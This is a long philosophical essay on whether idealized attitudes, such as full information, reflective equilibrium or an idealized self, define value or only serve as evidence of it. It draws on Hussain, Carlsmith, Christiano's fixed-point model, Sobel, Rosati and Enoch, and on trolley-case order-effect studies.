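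Hussain's *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012) examines what happens when a constructivist theory also applies to the evaluative claims it relies on. Constructivism is roughly the view that the outcome of some procedure settles what is good or what people ought to do. Suppose a constructivist holds that an act's being wrong consists only in the fact that people would condemn it after reflecting well. "Reflecting well" is an evaluative phrase, so the claim that people would condemn the act after reflecting well is partly evaluative. The constructivist must therefore apply the theory to that claim too, and hold that its truth consists only in the fact that people would accept it after reflecting well. This further claim is also partly evaluative, so the constructivist must apply the theory again, and so on without end.

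Hussain does not think this is obviously a vicious regress, because the constructivist need not be trying to explain the meaning of "wrong" to someone who does not know it. He is more concerned about a relative of Bertrand Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth. Russell pointed out that the false statement that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder could belong to a perfectly coherent set of statements. Hussain finds it hard to tell whether the corresponding objection is fatal to constructivism. *Can there be a global, interesting, coherent constructivism about practical reason?* is more pessimistic and gives reasons to suspect that no interesting version of the view could coherently cover all of practical reason.

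A theory avoids this regress if it can describe its procedure without evaluative terms. Hussain suggests that Railton's and Smith's theories might do this. But their defenders have to explain why a procedure described in neutral terms has authority over people who would rather be idealized in some other way.

### What the fully informed person has to go on

Even if everyone agreed that full information was the right idealization, there would still be a difficulty about which attitude to consult. Consider again the toy view on which the good is whatever a person would believe good with full information. A woman who now has full information wonders whether pleasure is good, and reasons as follows:

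1. Pleasure is good if and only if, and because, I would believe it good with full information.
2. I have full information.
3. So pleasure is good if and only if, and because, I believe it good.
4. So to find out whether to believe that pleasure is good, I must find out whether I believe it.

Whichever belief she forms will be true, so nothing she knows counts in favour of either. She is like someone asked whether the sentence "This sentence is true" is true. We can call that sentence true or false without contradicting ourselves, and nothing else settles which it is.

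She might reply that she can pay attention to what pleasure feels like and form her belief in response. But if the feeling is evidence that pleasure is good, pleasure seems to have been good before she formed the belief, as a realist would say. If the feeling is not evidence, it may cause her belief, but it gives her no reason to think the belief is true.

Carlsmith shows that choices can lead to the same loop. Suppose that what a person should do is whatever she would do with full information. She has the information and wonders what she should do. That depends on what she would do, but she would try to do what she should, so she has to ask again what that is. She can escape by simply choosing, and whatever she chooses will be right, but the theory doesn't help her choose.

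Desire may escape the loop because it can arise without any such deliberation. A hungry person who smells bread wants to eat it without first having to decide whether eating it would be good. If a theory defines the good by what she would desire with full information, she can get the information and notice what she wants. The same goes for liking, disgust, affection and the kind of caring Alfred feels for his puppy. Belief is different, because someone deciding whether to believe a claim normally looks for evidence that it is true, and on the toy view there is nothing to find until she has made up her mind. Hussain notes that special puzzles arise when a procedure's outcome is a belief in the very claim the procedure is meant to settle, and that the outcome could instead be an act, mere behaviour or an attitude other than belief.

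However, not every desire avoids the circularity. Someone may want to give money to charity only because she has concluded that giving is good. Defining the good in terms of that desire is still circular, with one extra step. A definition could avoid this by using only desires that do not depend on judgements about value, but it would then ignore many of the desires that people are proudest of. It would also have to rely on desires that simply come over people, such as Harriet's sadistic one, so the choice of procedure would matter even more, since only the procedure could remove desires like hers.

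### Why self-ratification is too weak

An idealization procedure is self-ratifying if the self it produces would endorse it. Carlsmith argues that this requirement is far too easy to meet, though it may seem a reasonable minimum because an idealized self who regretted the process that produced her would be a poor authority. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of whatever led to more paperclips, including the brainwashing, and he might well say it had shown him the truth. More generally, a process that gives people new values often gives them a reason to be glad of the process.

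*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raises a similar worry about reflective equilibrium. People stop reflecting when they no longer feel any urge to change their moral views. Their original values influence where they end up but play no part in the test for stopping. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This is hard unless she carelessly drops one of the two values. Her remaining views then fit together, and she has no motive to recover the lost one. Mistakes therefore tend to end reflection too soon, because a mistake that leads to a stable position is unlikely to be corrected.

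Christiano's model of considered judgement, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, lets us state the problem exactly. He wanted to know how a machine that was very good at prediction could find the right answers to questions, and he took his own considered judgement as the standard. In the model, he receives a question as a computer file and has a few days to answer it. He can reason, run experiments, write programs or talk to a friend. He can also enter any question into a function called J and get an answer immediately.

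R[J] is the function that gives the answers he would reach if he could consult J. Since he can consult J as often as he likes and also do other things, he expects R[J] to be at least as good as J. He defines his considered judgement as a J for which J = R[J], meaning that if he consulted J and thought for a few days, he would reach the answers J already gave.

It is not obvious that any such J exists. A contrarian could ask J the question he has been given and then give the opposite answer. He says "no" if J says "yes" and "yes" if J says "no", so neither of J's answers can match his. If J instead answers at random, saying "yes" with probability *p*, the contrarian says "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, and the two probabilities are equal when *p* is 1/2. Christiano allows J to be random, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees that there is at least one J with J = R[J]. For a single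 yes-or-no question, the theorem guarantees that any continuous rule that takes each number from 0 to 1 to a number in that range leaves at least one number unchanged. Such a number is called a fixed point, and there may be more than one.

The following illustration, which is not Christiano's, has three fixed points. A reflector faces a yes-or-no question about value. She puts it to J three times, independently, and gives the majority answer. If J says "yes" with probability *p*, the chance of three yeses is *p*³ and the chance of exactly two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). She therefore says "yes" with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the sum of the two. Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1.

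Now suppose she reflects in rounds, and her answers from each round serve as J in the next. The table shows her probability of saying "yes" from two starting points.

| Round | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

A reflector's slight initial doubt grows into a firm "no", and a slight initial inclination grows into a firm "yes". If she starts at exactly 1/2, she stays there, but the smallest push sends her to one of the firm answers. Both are self-ratifying. A reflector who consults a J that always says "no" will get three noes and say "no" herself, and the same holds for "yes". The question and the method are the same in both cases, so if self-ratification were enough to make an answer correct, both answers would be correct.

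The woman who wondered whether pleasure is good is in an even worse position. She can only report what she already believes, so *p* stays the same, and every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

The reflector can do better if she sometimes thinks for herself. Suppose she ignores J on more than a third of occasions, chosen at random, and works on the question directly, but otherwise follows the majority as before. The process now has only one fixed point, because the majority rule can widen a gap between two starting points by at most half in each round, and if she uses it less than two-thirds of the time, the gap shrinks instead. But the fixed point now depends on her unaided judgement, and if that is bad, the fixed point may be bad too.

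Christiano's chess example shows how this can work well. To find out whether White can win from a given position, he can consider each possible move and ask J about the resulting position. He can recognize checkmate without J, and he can work out the answers for earlier positions from there. He warns that if he forgot that a game can return to an earlier position, the value of a position might depend on itself, and J could then give it any value. On the definition reading, ethics seems to have no equivalent of checkmate. The nearest thing is a person's present confident judgements, which idealization was meant to improve.

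Christiano also considers a malignant case, an answer V that would lead him to answer V to every question. A J that always answered V would satisfy J = R[J]. He thinks this unlikely because he can answer some questions directly and can check his reasoning at great length, for instance by asking whether a step might introduce an error. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where checks help only if they remove errors faster than they create them. He also admits that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction, because she would not know to ask how to approach the question. He hopes that adults are past this threshold, but thinks his considered judgement is likely to be much wiser than he is even if they are not.

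These are good reasons to expect useful answers from the procedure, but they depend on some answers being errors whether or not the procedure would endorse them. That is not a problem on the heuristic reading. In his later comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano offered his small steps as a way to avoid accepting just any idealization that would endorse itself.

Other models of reflection also guarantee an end point. DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy group, describes a model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun in which a person alternately revises her commitments and her theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun proved that this process always reaches a fixed point, but their proof does not show that only one is possible. Rawls accepted that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium.

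A defender could also require the final values to keep some connection with the original ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a moderate version to Catherine Elgin, who gives a person's initial commitments a presumption in their favour that good reasons can override. This would exclude most brainwashing, but it is hard to say how strong the presumption should be. If it is very strong, people could again hardly be wrong about their values, and if it is weak, a brainwasher might still succeed by changing them gradually.

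It would not help with someone who was firmly committed to killing at random from the start. Defenders of reflective equilibrium as a method can answer this case by holding that a person may reach equilibrium and still be unjustified. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks we can accept that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that he is justified in holding the resulting principles. A subjectivist who thinks reaching equilibrium makes a person's values correct for that person cannot give this reply.

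## Idealized selves that disagree or cannot be recognized

Even if a defender of the definition settles on full information as the right idealization and can answer the charge of circularity, the idealized self might want things that the actual person can't make sense of.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith suggests that anyone with full information would be more like a god, though philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could become fully informed with a few modest improvements. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe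 asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is probably "no".

Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

If what is valuable relative to Joe is whatever he would value with full information, then galaxy Joe is right. Carlsmith is less sure, because galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Joe can't see, or he may have become an alien whose values have no more authority over Joe than a paperclip maximizer's.

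One might object that galaxy Joe isn't Joe. Carlsmith replies that a subjectivist needn't require them to be the same person, since some psychological continuity between them might be enough. But a dog enhanced until its brain was the size of a galaxy could also have that continuity with the original dog, and it would be strange to ask it whether to put the original down. If we ignore the enhanced dog, we need a reason to obey the enhanced human. A defender might say that people, unlike dogs, already want to understand things better and to be guided by what they would then think. This difference is real, but relying on it makes the idealized self's authority depend on the person's wish for guidance, and Joe may not want to be guided by a mind he can't understand.

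Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized agent would want. This is a bigger problem for the heuristic than for the definition, since there can be facts about value that nobody can discover. Joe doesn't have to guess what Galaxy Joe wants, because Galaxy Joe tells him, but Joe still has to decide whether to trust him. We often trust experts we can't follow. A patient can take a doctor's word about a drug because the doctor's other patients got better, by standards the patient accepts. Galaxy Joe might likewise prove reliable on everything Joe can check, including what will make Joe happy next year. But this wouldn't show that the changes that made Galaxy Joe so clever left him caring about the right things.

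### Insight or manipulation

The novel that turns altruists into egoists raises the same doubt about a much more ordinary change. An altruist who knows that it would convert her can predict her later opinion perfectly, but Carlsmith points out that she can't tell from the prediction whether that opinion would be right. He also gives a case, suggested by Carl Shulman, in which people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine regularly come to think of bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. The signal is the same kind they get from travel, good food or romantic love. Suppose a woman who cares about other things more than pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too.

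She could check the novel's arguments, but the machine gives her only an experience. What that experience is like seems to be a relevant fact, and an idealized self who has never used the machine doesn't know it. But if she has used it, it may have changed her values much as addiction does.

A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests using an idealized self who knows what future experiences would do to him but judges them by his current values. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want the idealization to treat the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin.

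This gives the right answer about heroin, but it may also rule out changes we would welcome. A man who has never wanted children may know that fathers usually come to love theirs more than anything else. If he judges that love only by his current values, he may treat it much as he treats the addict's craving. Experience changed both the father and the addict, and both may endorse the change, but most of us think only the father has learned something. We distinguish them partly by what we already think about children and heroin. We can do this if the claim is a heuristic, but not if it is a definition.

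### Can one mind appreciate every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, crazy88, later asked whether his objections also applied to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed as a way for an AI to work out what people want. Their summary and the outline in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* suggest the following version of Sobel's main argument:

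1. To determine which of a person's possible lives is best for her, the idealized self must evaluate all of them accurately.
2. Some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them.
3. Living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So a self who lived the lives one after another might evaluate the later ones inaccurately.
5. A self who forgot each life before starting the next could avoid this bias. But she would have to recover her memories to compare the lives, and suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it.
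6. So, if these are the only ways to experience all the lives, no single self can be relied on to rank them.

A woman could live either in a strict religious community, never doubting its teachings, or in a city as a sceptic. If she lived as a sceptic first, she could no longer experience the believer's life as someone to whom doubt never occurs. She could if we erased her memory in between. But once she remembered both lives, she might be embarrassed by what had felt like peace, and it is unclear whether the peace or the embarrassment should count.

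Sobel also thought that losing and recovering so many memories might drive the idealized self mad. We could require that she stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go mad. A self who had known much better lives might also judge that the actual person would be better off dead, like the A+ who would rather die than become stupider.

Rosati based a similar argument on the advisor's personality. As Norlin explains it, choosing peach ice cream over licorice does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of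 her own on which to base a preference.

Rosati has another argument that applies even if such an advisor is possible. It starts from the claim that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor must have the empathy that she lacks. The advisor may then want her to be more tactful, but the woman may not care what the advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Since what the advisor has to learn may change what motivates the advisor, this fits Loeb's diagnosis that full-information theories appeal to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, which no single theory can adequately accommodate.

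In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder advisor. This seems right, but the reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

Most replies to the argument about comparing lives reject one of its first two premises. Gwern thinks its weak point is the demand that the idealized self never err. If she may sometimes be wrong, she can also have incomplete information. He cites Stephen Campbell, who asks only for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, and points out that people cannot compare flavours of ice cream perfectly either. This is a good defence of the idealized self as a source of evidence, but it is harder to use for the definition. If one life is better than another because she ranks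 it higher, it is unclear how her ranking could be wrong. Anton Tupa rejects the second premise instead. He thinks she could judge a life from an accurate description of it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. This is plausible for a life full of torture, but less so for the believer's peace.

Norlin denies that Rosati has shown the advisor to be impossible. He adds that we could require all the information the person is capable of having, instead of all the information there is, and Rosati might accept such a theory. It would avoid the need for a god or a chameleon, but some lives might then remain unranked. Loeb objects to another limit, counting only the science of a person's own day, because it would make what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lived.

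Critics also object that Sobel imagines the idealized self as too human. A being with enough memory and a steadier mind might appreciate every life without going mad. But such a being would be much like galaxy Joe. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations idealization removes help to shape how people can value things. An advisor who keeps those limitations may be unable to appreciate every life, but if she loses them, it is unclear why her preferences should determine what is good for someone who still has them. This problem seems more serious than madness because it does not depend on how she gets her information.

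Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. Its members are versions of the person who developed from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and make trades. None of them needs amnesia, because none has to live every life. But the members cannot compare their own lives with all the others, and if most paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that this may not be an adequate account of what value is, but they think they would be better informed about what they value if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

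The parliament does not obviously solve the problem of an idealized self who thinks the actual person is better off dead. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that such a self would surely prefer to raise the person to its own level. The comment apparently by Yudkowsky attributes the problem to the human tendency to feel losses two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains. A self with consistent preferences would not treat an ordinary life as a loss just because its own life was better.

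### Different routes to different values

Sobel's remaining objection is that a person has too many idealized selves. Her outlook changes over time, so her idealized self today may give different advice from her idealized self in ten years, and it seems arbitrary to choose one of them. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Learning more about her future preferences won't help her choose, since she already knows what they will be.

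Even at a single time, a person can have idealized selves that disagree, because idealization can be path dependent. A fully informed person would eventually read every novel and have every relevant experience, but her final values might depend on the order in which she did so. Carlsmith thinks ordinary values often develop like this. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might have come to care about quite different things. In the comments, he guesses that many deliberators would be fairly sensitive to where they started, though he considers this an empirical question.

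Professional philosophers' sensitivity to the order of cases is some evidence of path dependence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

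All the participants rated Switch, a version of the choice to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In random order with Switch, they also rated either Push, a version of the footbridge case, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the vehicle's path. The scale ran from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Switch's average rating was 3.2 when participants saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, on the good and bad sides of the neutral point respectively. Participants who saw Switch second were also more likely to give both acts the same rating.

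| Participants and cases | Gave both acts the same rating, Switch first | Gave both acts the same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists shifted more than the other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. They took a median of 98 seconds to respond to the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order effect was no smaller. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy blog, reports that later work has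 confirmed the findings about philosophers.

The order of the cases had a less consistent effect on whether philosophers accepted general principles. In the first study, 62% of those who saw Switch first accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. There was no detectable difference in the second study, where 59% accepted the principle after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. So the order may have changed how people applied their principles without changing which principles they held.

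We can learn very little about ideal conditions from these experiments. The participants spent a minute or two on each case, while an idealized self could see the cases in every order, learn about order effects and take as long as she liked. She would probably notice the inconsistency, but she would still have to decide whether to judge Switch as harshly as Push, and the experiments don't show which order led to the better judgement.

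The second study also tested the effect of wording. Philosophers chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and one that might save all of them or none. When the options described how many would die, 79% chose the gamble, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. An idealized self would see that the descriptions were equivalent, but she would still have to decide whether to gamble.

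Surveys of philosophers' opinions are even weaker evidence. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers found no majority among professional philosophers for any of the main families of ethical theory. But the respondents had different starting points and had read different things, so their disagreement does not show that one person's idealized selves would disagree, or that these philosophers would still disagree after a thousand years of discussion.

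### Coherent selves who value terrible things

Some idealized selves might have appalling values even if they were perfectly consistent. Besides the suffering maximizer, Carlsmith mentions coherent agents who want to eat bricks, and others who do not care about future agony or about anything that will happen on a future Tuesday.

Suppose a man can accept a mild pain today or agony next month. He knows exactly what the agony will be like and that he will bitterly regret choosing it, but he doesn't care about pain he isn't feeling now. If even a perfect forecast would leave him indifferent to the agony, Sidgwick's first definition implies that choosing it is better for him on the whole. A defender might reply that nobody could vividly imagine agony without wanting to avoid it. This may be true of nearly all people, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. We could also consult the man as he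 will be next month, but then he would have two idealized selves who disagreed.

A subjectivist can make these conclusions sound less shocking by using "bad" to mean whatever her own idealized self would oppose. She can then truly say that maximizing suffering is bad. But the suffering maximizer could likewise define "bad" by what its own idealized self would oppose, and Carlsmith doesn't think these choices of wording change the basic picture.

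A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Harriet has more reason to worry, since she already has a sadistic desire that the procedure might leave in place.

### Would the idealized selves agree?

A defender may hope that a person's idealized selves would converge. Perhaps the order in which a person reads things stops mattering once she has read everything and thought about it long enough, and perhaps very different procedures eventually lead to much the same values. Carlsmith allows that this may happen and says it would be convenient. But the definition does not imply it, and there is little evidence for it. It also fits poorly with Hume's view that people who shared all the facts need not share their aims. Still, one person's idealized selves have a common starting point, so they may be more likely to agree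 than whole societies are.

Even if the selves agreed, they might all be wrong. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Similarly, ten thermometers in the same patch of sun may all show the wrong temperature. On the heuristic reading, agreement is better evidence when the selves reached it by routes unlikely to go wrong in the same way. On the definition reading, if all the selves come to hold the values the idea promotes, it is hard to say that they are mistaken.

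Another reply is that we can tolerate some disagreement, just as we can say that some people are clearly bald without knowing exactly how much hair a person must lose to be bald. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could or to maximize helium, and he thinks none of the remotely plausible ones would want to torture cats. They might agree that these would be terrible uses of his resources even if they disagreed about which incomprehensible goods to pursue.

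Suppose that Francene's three plausible idealized selves rank her possible holidays as follows:

| Idealized self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Flooded campsite |
| B | San Francisco | Los Angeles | New York | Flooded campsite |
| C | Los Angeles | New York | San Francisco | Flooded campsite |

All three put the flooded campsite last, so Francene can rule it out without knowing which of them to trust. But two of the three prefer New York to San Francisco, two prefer San Francisco to Los Angeles, and two prefer Los Angeles to New York. Going by majority vote would give her the circular preferences that idealization was meant to remove.

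The three selves are still useful as a guide. Francene can avoid the campsite and choose a city in some other way. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his own selves. Any of them might create a world that is better, from his present perspective, than the one he would create without further reflection. They can all be better guides than he is now, even if none is uniquely qualified.

A definition also has to determine what is true about the cities. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests calling two lives incomparable when some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other. He points out that a good account of baldness should not draw a sharp line between heads with nearly the same amount of hair. This is reasonable for close cases, but idealized selves might disagree about much larger questions, such as whether to fill the world with happy puppies or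 with patterns of light. The definition would then imply that neither world was better relative to Joe, even if all his idealized selves thought the choice enormously important.

The appeal to agreement also depends on which selves we count as plausible. Suppose that one in a hundred otherwise acceptable procedures would turn Joe into someone like Voldemort, who wants to torture cats. When Joe is looking for guidance, he can ignore that self because he is already confident that torturing cats is wrong. A defender of the definition can't exclude that self for the same reason. She could look for an independent fault in the procedure. Or she could side with the other ninety-nine selves, but then she would have to explain why the number of procedures that lead to a value should affect whether Joe ought to accept it.

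## Why idealize at all, and what the heuristic is evidence of

Before choosing among Joe's possible selves, a defender of the definition has to explain why any of them, rather than Joe with his actual attitudes, should settle what is valuable relative to him. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that people who think attitudes create value have no good explanation. He applied this objection to all theories that appeal to idealized attitudes, whether about well-being, reasons for action or morality.

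### Enoch's watch

It makes sense to charge a watch's battery or clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and its owner would no longer have that reason to maintain it.

If some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes, we can prefer the attitudes of calm, well-informed people for the same reason that we prefer a watch in good order. Sobel summarizes Enoch's case in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, which he wrote as a reply to it. The case runs roughly as follows:

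1. If attitudes make things good, they must be either the attitudes people actually have or the ones they would have if idealized.
2. Actual attitudes give the wrong verdicts. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who mistakes petrol for gin wants to drink it, but drinking it would not be good for him.
3. Idealized attitudes may give the right verdicts, but a theory needs some reason to idealize besides getting the verdicts right.
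4. The natural reason is that idealizing helps people detect values that are there anyway.
5. A subjectivist must reject that reason, and the others that subjectivists have given do not work.

Enoch defends the third step by pointing out that many theories could match the right verdicts. Even a long enough list of good things would match them, without explaining anything. He also suspects that subjectivists would use actual attitudes if they could. Actual attitudes are obviously connected to what moves a person, and subjectivists seem to idealize them only to correct the results.

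Lewis had suggested another reason to idealize. When people wonder whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires most when they know a lot about what they desire. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they implicitly, and perhaps falsely, believe in independent values and are trying to detect them.

Enoch grants that his argument does not defeat subjectivist theories that treat ordinary thinking about value as confused and propose a revised notion that keeps most of what was useful in the old one. We could treat colour in a similar way. Someone who learns that colours depend partly on the viewer can still prefer to choose curtains in daylight rather than under a yellow street lamp. Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind. But a revisionist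 still has to decide which idealization to build into the new notion, and ordinary practice gives little guidance about whether the idealized self should have a galaxy-sized brain.

### Reasons a subjectivist can give

Sobel thinks subjectivists had a good reason to idealize all along, because an informed person knows what she is choosing. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They could do all this without anyone knowing what result to expect. They want her to find out what each flavour is like, so that her liking can settle which is best. They are not trying to detect which flavour is best regardless of what she likes.

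The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart pictures a happy marriage, but the marriage would not be happy. Sobel argues that if wanting a thing makes it good for someone, the desire has to respond to the thing as it is, not as she falsely imagines it. So a subjectivist can have a reason to inform her without believing in independent values, because the information corrects her view of an ordinary fact, namely what the marriage would be like.

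He also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Subjectivists want a person's good to suit her, but something can suit her before she wants it. Pineapple, for example, suits someone who has never tasted it but would love it. It would also be strange for a visitor to a town to avoid asking local people where to eat because their answers might give him new desires.

Sobel's argument is a convincing defence of giving people accurate information about their options, and it explains why Alfred's idealized self should know that his puppy is a robot. But it doesn't justify the other idealizations. Harriet may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like, so the argument gives us no reason to disregard her desire for it. It also doesn't break Francene's cycle of preferences. And if learning about snails made someone want to count blades of grass, that desire would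 still qualify, as long as the person knew what counting grass was like.

Sobel accepts that his reason for idealizing is only as good as the forecast idealization can provide. His own earlier argument about comparing possible lives suggests that a complete forecast may be impossible. He claims to have answered only Enoch's objection, not objections of this kind, and Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that even the objection Sobel claimed to have answered still stood.

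In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen finds a different reason to idealize in David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions run into practical problems, so they learn to discount some reactions and rely on others. Two neighbours might each resent the other's noise while excusing their own. If they agree to go by what a bystander would resent, they can stop quarrelling, even if there is no independent fact about how much noise is too much.

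To apply this to Enoch's example, suppose a town decides that its official time is whatever the town hall clock shows. The clock can't then be wrong about the official time, so Enoch is right that people who maintain it are not trying to make it more accurate. But they still have a good reason to keep it running evenly, because it is hard to arrange meetings or bake bread by a clock that speeds up and slows down.

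Kauppinen thinks different problems call for different ideal judges, such as an impartial spectator in morality and an ideal critic in art. He imagines an entertainer called Lady Giga who dresses very inventively but is mean to her assistants. The critic may endorse admiring her while the spectator does not, and neither is mistaken.

This approach can justify calmness and impartiality, which Sobel's argument can't. But whether people have a practical problem depends on what they want. The neighbours need a bystander's view because they would like some peace, and two people who enjoyed quarrelling might not need one. So the reason for idealizing depends on attitudes people already have, and it is unclear what we could say to someone who is content with her immediate reactions.

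Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that subjectivism at its core requires us to idealize people's favourable attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a theory. If subjectivism itself requires some idealization, Enoch is wrong to treat actual attitudes as the default. But this would not necessarily help theories that appeal to full information. Working out what a person's present attitudes amount to when taken together is different from asking what attitudes she would have if she knew more, and a reason to do the first may not be a reason to do the second.

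### Subjectivism without idealization

A subjectivist could also accept Enoch's argument and go back to actual attitudes. Sobel describes a version of subjectivism by Donald Hubin that counts only what people actually want for its own sake. The man with the petrol wanted it only as a means to a pleasant drink, so Hubin can explain his mistake without idealizing him. If someone gets what she thought she wanted for its own sake and is disappointed, her disappointment is a sign that she never wanted it that way.

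Enoch replies that Hubin must also explain why some desires count and others don't. This seems too demanding. If we want something only as a means to an end and learn that it won't serve that end, we no longer have a reason to want it. A subjectivist doesn't need independent values to explain why such a desire shouldn't count.

Subjectivists often defend idealization by pointing to people who have adapted their preferences to oppression. A woman whose family never let her go to school might sincerely say that she has no wish to read, yet it seems that reading could still benefit her. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such cases count against idealization, and that it is a mistake to erase or replace these attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions of autonomy. He thinks the most natural form of subjectivism without idealization can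 explain why satisfying adapted preferences is not all that matters to a person's well-being. A subjectivist might point out, for example, that the woman also wants things that reading would help her get, such as a better job or regular news from her sister.

These theories avoid Enoch's objection, but they limit the mistakes a person can make. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, a 2006 blog post, criticizes the cruder view that whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for her. It points out that she would then already be as morally discerning as she could be, and would have no reason to reflect. Hubin's theory leaves her more to discover, including what she really wants for its own sake and how to get it. But if Cindy stops caring about average happiness and starts caring about total happiness, his theory seems to imply that what is good relative to her has changed, not that she has corrected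 a mistake.

Enoch could say that the wish to leave room for moral progress is just another wish for better verdicts. That seems right, although many people would rather have an unexplained idealization than a theory on which they can't be wrong about their ends. The replies to Enoch justify giving people accurate information, and they sometimes justify making people calmer or more impartial when that serves purposes they already have. None of them shows why an idealized self should be the final authority on a person's ends.

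### What the idealized self's judgement could be tracking

Enoch's objection does not apply to the heuristic reading. Someone who treats an idealized self's judgement as evidence can say that idealization makes the judgement more reliable, just as charging the battery does for a watch. But she has to say what the judgement is reliable about.

A realist can say that the heuristic is a reliable guide to independent values, but only if a person's judgements already have some connection with those values. Otherwise, becoming calmer and better informed would not help her detect them, just as charging a watch does not correct it if nobody has set it to the right time. As Carlsmith complains, realists have little to say about this connection, beyond suggesting that mathematics and philosophy may have the same problem.

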